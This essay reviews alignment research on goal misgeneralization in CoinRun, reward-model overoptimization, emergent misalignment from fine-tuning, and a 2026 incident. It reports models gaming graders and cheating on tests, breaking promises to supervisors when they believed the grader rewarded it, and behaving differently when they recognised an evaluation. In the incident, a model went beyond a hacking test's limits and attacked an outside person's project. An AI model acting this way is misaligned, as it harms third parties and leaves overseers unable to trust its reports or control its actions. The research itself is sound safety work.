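CoinRun is a simple platform game. A character starts at the left of a level, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many as its designers like. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

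The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. But when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, dodging monsters as well as before. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills outside its training distribution but uses them to pursue something other than what earned it reward. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent can cause bad outcomes that an unskilled one never would.

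Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5%, because a character that crosses the whole level often bumps into the coin by accident. The agent's extra 3.6 points may only reflect skill at staying alive, rather than any pursuit of the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

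The goals "get the coin" and "go right" both give a perfect score on all 100,000 training levels, just as "he dislikes nuts" and "he is allergic to nuts" both fitted every dinner the cook had seen. Another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals.

"Go right" was only one guess about what the agent had learned, since it could also have been heading for the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference. One training run had therefore produced different wrong goals in two parts of the same agent.

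When the data fit several goals, which one the learner adopts depends on its prior. In another experiment by the same team, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials). Nothing in training indicated whether the designers meant colour or shape, so the preference for colour came from the learner.

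### Two thousand levels out of a hundred thousand

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets in which some levels had the coin in a random place. Moving it in just 2% of the levels, or 2,000 in a training set of 100,000, greatly reduced the failures, and moving it in more reduced them further. The agent learned to jump and dodge from the other 98,000, but those levels contained no information about whether the coin mattered.

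The training levels don't have to include every situation the agent will meet later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere in new levels. The variation in coin position was apparently enough to make "go to the far end" a worse strategy in training than "go to the coin".

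The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had already become an imperfect guide.

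The amount of training matters too, even with well-chosen examples. In a maze study from *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the maze in the others. In most episodes, therefore, going to the cheese and going to the corner were different behaviors. The agent still went through a stage of heading for the top left and picking up the cheese if it was on the way. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later. Stopping training during the earlier stage would have produced an agent with the wrong goal, even though the training data could teach the right one.

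Armstrong and colleagues asked a person one question instead of collecting more rewarded examples. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and constructed two reward functions that both fitted its earlier training. The person looked at a picture illustrating each function and chose the right one, which provided one bit of information. After practising with that function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for a version that never received the answer and pursued the average of the two.

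These results come from a company promoting its proprietary method, and the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The answer was also useful only because someone had already moved the coin. Until the agent encountered the coin away from the end of the level, it had no basis for treating the two as separate goals. Similarly, the cook can ask the old man about an allergy only if it occurs to her that he might have one.

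### What happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model

CoinRun's designers had an exact reward function, but chatbot developers usually have only a reward model trained on preference comparisons, and they train a policy to get high scores from it. The reward model's accuracy, discussed earlier, is measured on a fixed set of answers. Training moves the policy toward answers that score highly, including ones that the reward model overrates. More optimization makes the policy's answers less like the ones used to measure accuracy.

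Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to see how quickly this goes wrong, which required far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

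They did this in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. They used the *KL divergence* to measure how far each method moved the policy from the original. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its original one. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9.

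Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score is approximately

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. In both formulas, α represents the benefit of optimizing and β the rate at which the proxy's errors eat it away. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β.

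Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, for a gain of 0.8. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the gain has disappeared, although the proxy score has kept rising. If a better proxy halved β, the peak would move to d = 4 and be twice as high.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike.

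The decline shows that the proxy score is not just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If it were, and the noise varied as much as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, and the gold score would never fall. So either the noise has a different distribution, or the policy is finding answers where the usual relation between proxy and gold no longer holds.

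With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above 2,000, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the damage from overoptimization. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may be specific to this experiment, which used GPT-3 models and general instructions. The simulated robot mentioned earlier learned a backflip from about 900. Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies didn't need many fewer comparisons to cross the threshold, but they say this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI.

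To keep the policy close to the original, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the two policies. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the formula from reinforcement learning to direct preference optimization and other methods that skip the reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

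Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues later supplied part of the answer with their square-root curve, but it covers only the gain at the best number of candidates and leaves out the decline. All three studies used a model as the judge. With human judges, the peak could come earlier or later, particularly if the policy produces answers that fool people and models in different ways.

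### Why a low average error guarantees little

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can be almost perfect on its training distribution and still lead to a terrible policy. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and define the model's error as the average difference between its scores and the true rewards over the training distribution. They ask how small this error must be before someone can safely adopt whichever policy the model scores highest.

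A good training score is reassuring if the data cover every action in every situation. Suppose each of these combinations makes up at least a share p of the training distribution. If the average error is ε, no single score can be wrong by more than ε/p, because a larger error would by itself push the average above ε. The chosen policy can then fall short of the best one by at most 2ε/p per step, since the scores for each policy can be off by up to ε/p.

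In practice p is tiny. With a million combinations of situation and action, p can't exceed one in a million. By this calculation, the average error must be below one in 20 million to guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.1 per step.

Without such a small error, the guarantee can fail completely. For any error ε, if a bad policy's situations and actions make up less than ε of the training distribution, some reward model has an error below ε but still ranks that policy first. One such model gives the maximum score of 1 to everything the bad policy does and scores everything else correctly. Its wrong scores are each off by at most 1 and affect less than ε of the data, so its average error stays below ε. But the bad policy earns the maximum at every step, so no other policy can beat it.

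Suppose the cook knows 1,000 dishes, and each appeared equally often in her training data. One contains the refined peanut oil and would kill the old man, so its true score is 0. The best of the other dishes has a true score of 0.9. Her reward model scores the peanut oil dish 1 and every other dish correctly, so its average error is 0.001.

If she picks dishes at random, she will serve the deadly one about once in 1,000 dinners. If she always serves the highest-scoring dish, she will serve the deadly one tonight. Best-of-n sampling, in which she draws n dishes at random and serves the one with the highest score, lies between the two. The chance of serving the deadly dish is 1% with ten draws, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. These cases all use the same reward model and differ only in the amount of optimization.

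Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures can occur even with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The penalty discourages choosing a rare dish, but a large enough overestimate outweighs it.

Choosing the training distribution more carefully may not help if there are too many harmful policies to cover. Suppose 101 harmful policies have no combination of situation and action in common. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one policy makes up less than 1%. A reward model with an error of 1% could then rank that policy first, whatever training distribution the developer chose.

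The theorem shows that a reward model can have low error and still be bad, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a model. A model that learned about nut allergies in pretraining would be unlikely to give the peanut oil dish the top score. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on new comparisons were about equally robust to optimization. Low error is therefore, on average, a useful sign of a good reward model, though it doesn't guarantee one.

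It would help the cook most to check the dishes her reward model scores highest. One correct label for the peanut oil dish would prevent the disaster, while thousands of labels for other dishes might not affect it. Similarly, there is reason to collect new comparisons on the answers an optimized chatbot actually gives, since those most need correct scores.

### Models that side with their grader

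A language model in training can also learn to pursue the score itself. In much of their recent training, models attempt tasks such as coding problems, and an automated process called the *grader* scores the results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

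To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of the same model different false beliefs by training them on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They didn't just put this information in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

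They ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a capabilities training run with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest only when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as whether to write double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. Later versions again sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, the results changed little during training, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to documents.

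The effect may depend on the model and its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 results, but it gives some reason to doubt that such training always has this effect.

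Training on tasks with flawed graders seems to make reward-seeking worse. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find. The model often cheated on graded tasks but still refused ordinary users who asked for help with a terrorist plot. Its refusals broke down when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. An evaluation without those cues would have missed the problem.

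Reward-seeking is harder to train away than the CoinRun agent's habit of running right. Designers could move the coin, and an agent that ran to the end of the level would then score badly. But a model that pursues the grader's approval scores well on any task where it correctly guesses what the grader will reward. If the grader's judgement differs from the developers' intentions on a training task, the grader is by definition rewarding the wrong thing, and training on that task will strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a wider training distribution is enough to remove it.

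### When variety favours the wrong strategy

More varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. A trait can spread during reinforcement learning without anyone choosing to reward it, if it tends to accompany high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency depends on the covariance between having the trait and earning reward.

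Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts score 0.7 on average and the others score 0.5. The covariance between thinking about the grader and the score is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.018, so one update with a step size of 1 would raise the share from 10% to about 11.8%. The change would be the same if thinking about the grader had no effect on the score and was just more common in better attempts. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training.

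Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces another framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Arguments about these pressures have mostly been qualitative so far, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them.

Some traits are useful in only one kind of task, while others are useful in many. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

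Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates, spread evenly across ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets reinforced at most 100 times. With 500 environments, it gets reinforced at most twice. The strategy "work out what the grader wants and do that" could help in every environment, so it can be reinforced up to 1,000 times in either case. Variety favors this strategy only because it reduces how often the narrower tricks are reinforced.

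*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, enough variety in the training environments can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it was before training. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety required by about the same factor. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that reward-seeking must transfer between environments more easily than the model can learn the separate skills, and that developers might weaken this advantage by rewarding how a model works as well as its final result.

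In CoinRun, moving the coin removes "go right" because that strategy fails when the coin is elsewhere. Similar variety removes many other narrow shortcuts, but it doesn't remove one that works everywhere. An agent could therefore learn to please any grader and still get an excellent score on all of a very diverse training set.

Doing what the developers intend also works across environments, so the argument doesn't show that variety favours reward-seeking over good intentions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about scheming, in which a model seeks approval to serve a hidden long-term goal. Scheming also applies in every context, and widely useful patterns of thought may get more reinforcement whatever their aim. Which general strategy training favours then depends on other things, such as how common each was before training and how often the grader makes mistakes.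 Every mistake a model can anticipate gives reward-seeking an advantage over doing the task properly.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can instil good traits that generalise. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, trained models on realistic scenarios and rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in domains they weren't trained on, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. A reward-seeking model could also do well on such tests if it expected graders to value good behaviour, so the scores alone don't show why the models improved.

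Falling rates of cheating are ambiguous for the same reason. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models cheated at least 10% of the time. The models that cheated least may care more about doing the task, or they may have learned that graders now penalise cheating. Finding out which would require changing what the models believe about their graders and checking whether they still do the task honestly.

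## How a few thousand examples change a pretrained model

A pretrained language model already contains a lot of information about what people want, so its developers may need far fewer examples to shape its behaviour than the formulas for inexperienced learners imply. Training on a few hundred to a few thousand examples changes how such models behave, often well beyond the situations in the examples and sometimes in ways nobody intended.

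### The case for a short instruction

Hilton's *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* describes the extreme case, in which developers first teach a model everything about how people would evaluate its outputs, without using any human labels. They then need only a tiny amount of human data to get the model to treat the result of that evaluation as its objective. This is why Hilton says that "be intent aligned" carries very little information for a model that understands it.

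Hilton gives other reasons to expect the data requirement to shrink. Larger models learn a given task from fewer examples, especially after pretraining. Developers usually train a model further in several rounds of *fine-tuning*, and data quality may matter greatly only in the last few. Models could also do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people.

There are also reasons to think more data could be needed. For models trained from scratch, the formulas that predict performance have separate terms for the size of the model and the number of examples, so even an infinitely large model would need data. Those formulas don't cover pretrained models, but Hilton expects that they also need some minimum amount of data. Training in which models supply most of the judgements might be unstable, and developers might then want more human data as a safeguard.

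Hilton also worries that a model that knows exactly how people evaluate it could exploit the evaluation. This objection is stronger now than when he wrote in 2022, because the late version of o3 described in the previous section sided with whatever it believed its grader rewarded. A model whose objective is the result of an evaluation is reward-seeking by design, which is safe only if the evaluation has no faults the model can find.

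The amount of data needed affects how developers should work. With a small dataset, they could examine every example closely and perhaps consult the public about it. With a large one, they have to delegate the work, which requires training materials and checks for careless or malicious labellers. One reader gave the example of Google, which employs thousands of people to rate search results and trains them with a 200-page handbook. Another thought developers should aim for less than a few hundred hours of human feedback. Hilton replied that recent systems had used thousands of hours, and that developers could probably afford far more, since they would be willing to spend at least 1% of their training costs on alignment.

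A third reader worried that a model that becomes highly capable before anyone tries to align it may already have a goal of its own, and could use its understanding of people to fake the behaviour they want. The same understanding that makes a short instruction sufficient would then make it hard to check whether the instruction had worked.

### From 25 rated actions to 25 new ones

Prior knowledge helps a learner generalise about values only if the learner groups actions roughly as people do. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was. Each learner received a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from one of about 20 language models.

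For 1,000 rounds, the learner chose among 25 of the actions and received the rating of its choice, with a little random noise added. Then it chose among the other 25 without feedback. Learners whose tables agreed more closely with people's judgements of similarity chose better actions in both phases, and fewer immoral ones. The learner saw each rated action 40 times on average, but because the noise was small, the repeated ratings gave it little more information than 25 judgements would have.

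A simple case shows why similarity matters so much. Suppose the learner knows that two actions are both rated −3, where 0 is neutral. On a scale where an action's similarity to itself is 1, the two have a similarity of 0.5, and a new action has a similarity of s to each of them. The learner's prediction for the new action is then

s × (−3 − 3) / (1 + 0.5) = −4s

If s is 0.75, the learner predicts −3 and treats the new action as equally bad. If s is only 0.25 in its table, it predicts −1 and mistakes a serious wrong for a minor one. Wynn and colleagues show that errors in the similarity between new and familiar actions do more damage than errors in the similarity among familiar ones, and their results with human ratings agreed with this.

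They repeated the experiment with ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness, and found the same pattern with one exception. Human-like similarities did not significantly help the learner predict how difficult new actions would be, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing the action. They were also not the best similarities for learning a rating unrelated to values, the number of characters in the description.

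The experiment used only 50 actions, all from one category of one dataset. The raters were English speakers in the United States, and averaging their ratings hid any disagreement. The learner was a simple program built to seek high ratings, so it acted on whatever it had learned, which a language model may not do.

### A thousand good answers

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a large language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. They called the model LIMA, for "less is more for alignment". Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style of answer to give.

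Later work supported this for style, but less so for ability. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues got pretrained models to behave fairly similarly to fine-tuned ones by putting a few example answers in the prompt. They found that fine-tuning mostly changed the models' use of stylistic words. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT impressed human judges with a confident style but were no better at getting facts right. In 2024, Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues reported that performance on tasks such as maths kept improving with more fine-tuning examples.

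LIMA is weak evidence about values because only 13 of its training prompts involved harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, which is impressive for 13 examples but far from good enough for a public chatbot.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can greatly change a model's behavior, including for the worse. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model almost never did. This is the *emergent misalignment* mentioned in the section on demonstrations.

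The control datasets help explain this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The answers in the second control were still insecure, but there was an innocent reason for writing them, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The model's later behaviour depended on what the examples suggested about whoever was answering. The number of distinct examples also mattered. The effect was much weaker when Betley and colleagues used only 500 and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same.

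In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training reacted in much the same way, so the misalignment didn't come merely from undoing safety training.

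Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. They conclude that such misalignment is "easy to specify", since rewards carry so little information, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

This is Hilton's argument applied to bad behaviour. If a model already has a concept of malice, a little data can be enough to make it malicious in general, and the same should hold for a concept of good intentions. Reversing the damage took even less data than causing it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on harmless examples, and 200 were enough to remove the misalignment their test could detect.

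But the same experiment also shows a risk of small datasets. Someone who wanted a model that writes insecure code, perhaps to test a program that looks for flaws, would have chosen these 6,000 examples and got a model that also recommends crimes. "Write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the examples, just as two goals fit every level of CoinRun, so the model's behavior on other prompts depended on its prior.

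Even fewer examples can be enough to instil a particular bad habit. For its tests, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained some models to flatter users, using about 20 examples repeated ten times, and others to cheat on tasks, using about 1,000 examples repeated five times.

### Why the change spreads

One explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model could already play. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million *features*, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

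If fine-tuning only had to select one of 2.1 million existing features, it would need to convey about 21 bits. By the formula for finite lists in the first section, fewer than 1,800 examples would be enough for 95% confidence and a 1% error rate. The comparison is rough, since strengthening a feature isn't the same as adopting a rule, but it shows how 6,000 examples could have such a broad effect.

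Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for the origin of such features and found many stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features in four open models led to misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and other adjustments brought misaligned models almost back to normal. On this account, a model learns villainous personas during pretraining, and the bad examples activate them.

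In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that a model generalises from bad examples as it would from any others, mostly to similar prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the models gave nastier answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and nastiness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance made no difference when they instead told a model to play an evil character. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning does something other than switch the model to a new persona.

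The format of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The rewritten datasets were on average about half as effective. They also identified an internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, which is hard to explain if all such models share one evil character.

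The correlation for single prompts is probably weaker than −0.73, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular prompts would be afterwards. None of the different training schedules they tried fitted the narrow data as well while doing clearly less damage elsewhere.

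Both accounts could be partly right, since prompts that resemble the training data might activate a villainous feature more strongly. The difference matters for anyone who hopes to instil good values with a small dataset. If training selects a character, a few thousand good examples might improve behaviour everywhere. If the examples' influence weakens as situations become less like them, the model will behave best in familiar situations and worst in unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested only harmful data, so the influence of good examples may not weaken in the same way, but it would be surprising if it didn't weaken at all.

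### Training from written principles

Developers can also write down the values they want and have the model produce its own examples. In *constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its answers using 16 short principles. It then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons. People labelled answers for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

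People therefore wrote only a page or two about harm, and the model generated about 180,000 comparisons from it. For each comparison, the model applied a principle to a particular case, using what it had learned about harm in pretraining. The method saves human effort, but it doesn't show that a few examples are enough to train a model. The principles have also become longer. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has more than 20,000 words, and much of it explains the reasons for its guidance.

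A later method trains a model to recall written rules and reason about them before it acts. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research used it to teach o3 a set of principles against acting covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from its users. Across 26 tests that differed from the training situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced covert actions. It is therefore uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

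### Ten failures and 2,400 examples

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide more recent evidence on how much data it takes to correct specific failures. They had AI agents try to reduce ten failures in small open models, with about two to seven billion parameters. The failures included lying under pressure, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, making unsupported claims and complying with disguised harmful requests. The agents wrote training programs, checked their scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

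Each program could train a model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor and couldn't use answers from any stronger model. About three quarters of the programs used text that the small model had generated. The model could therefore already produce much of the better behaviour, and training made that behaviour more frequent.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests at once, and a program that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues then used a further test that the agents had never seen, and the top program improved on the original model for all ten failures. Most of the gains also appeared in longer conversations with an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The best programs beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and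 no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

These improvements were often partial. In two of the runs on giving in to users, the best programs closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

Larger training sets didn't lead to better scores. But when the agents optimized for only one test, their improvement didn't generalise. So varying the tests that defined success seems to have mattered more than adding training examples, much as moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped more than adding levels of the same kind.

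Chen and colleagues also tried this on a much stronger model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and scored the results with automated audits that covered all ten failures. The best dataset from more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours had about 2,400 examples, taken from simple templates and public collections.

| Model | Alignment data | Score on the audits |
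|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.8 with the best new dataset | about 2,400 examples, plus some earlier training | 65% |
| Released Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's full alignment training | 72% |

For comparison, training the open model Tülu 3 took roughly 300,000 preference comparisons. A model that already represents the relevant concepts well apparently needs only a small fraction of that number to improve on ten known faults.

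The early version of the model had already had some supervised training on data relevant to alignment before it was trained on the 2,400 examples. The 65% is also somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of more than 50 attempts on the same audits that guided the search. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made o3 side more with its grader.

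The method also requires someone to have identified and measured the fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has nothing to optimize if a failure is too new or too rare to have a test.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Most of these tests measure what a model writes in fairly short exchanges. A model might give excellent answers about right and wrong and then act differently during a long task. An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to compare the two. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a practice target. The model went beyond the target and tried to attack a software project run by someone who had nothing to do with the test.

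UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went outside the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, all with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation. Models on long tasks often work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Starting from each version, they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

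With about four additions stating facts that made an attack wrong, the model usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside the limits. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that told it outright not to attack, which reduced the attacks to three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

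Mythos 5 often said partway through the task that the maintainer was part of the simulation, but it gave bad reasons. An honest mistake about this could excuse the models, since their values wouldn't be at fault. But Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, for example, as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Honest mistakes would presumably have pointed both ways. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

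The models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. This is a hypothesis, because they had no access to the details of that training. If it is right, asking the model more questions about harm would have made it look safer without revealing the problem, and training it on more such questions might not have helped.

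They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tests in which the models could attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

A low rate of attacks doesn't always reflect good values. GPT-5.5 never got as far as delivering an attack, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles. Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the limits of the task. The two models behaved almost identically in these tests, but they might behave very differently if attacking became easier.

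Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5. The possibility that their alignment was being tested also came up much more often in their runs than in Mythos 5's, where it came up in only 2%. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better values, because it could also come from better recognition of tests.

The incident supports Soares's point from the first section that a model can know what people would condemn and do it anyway. It is weaker evidence against Pope's opposing claim that training can easily connect a model's values to its decisions, because a plain instruction usually worked and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of Mythos 5's alignment training involved long tasks like this one.
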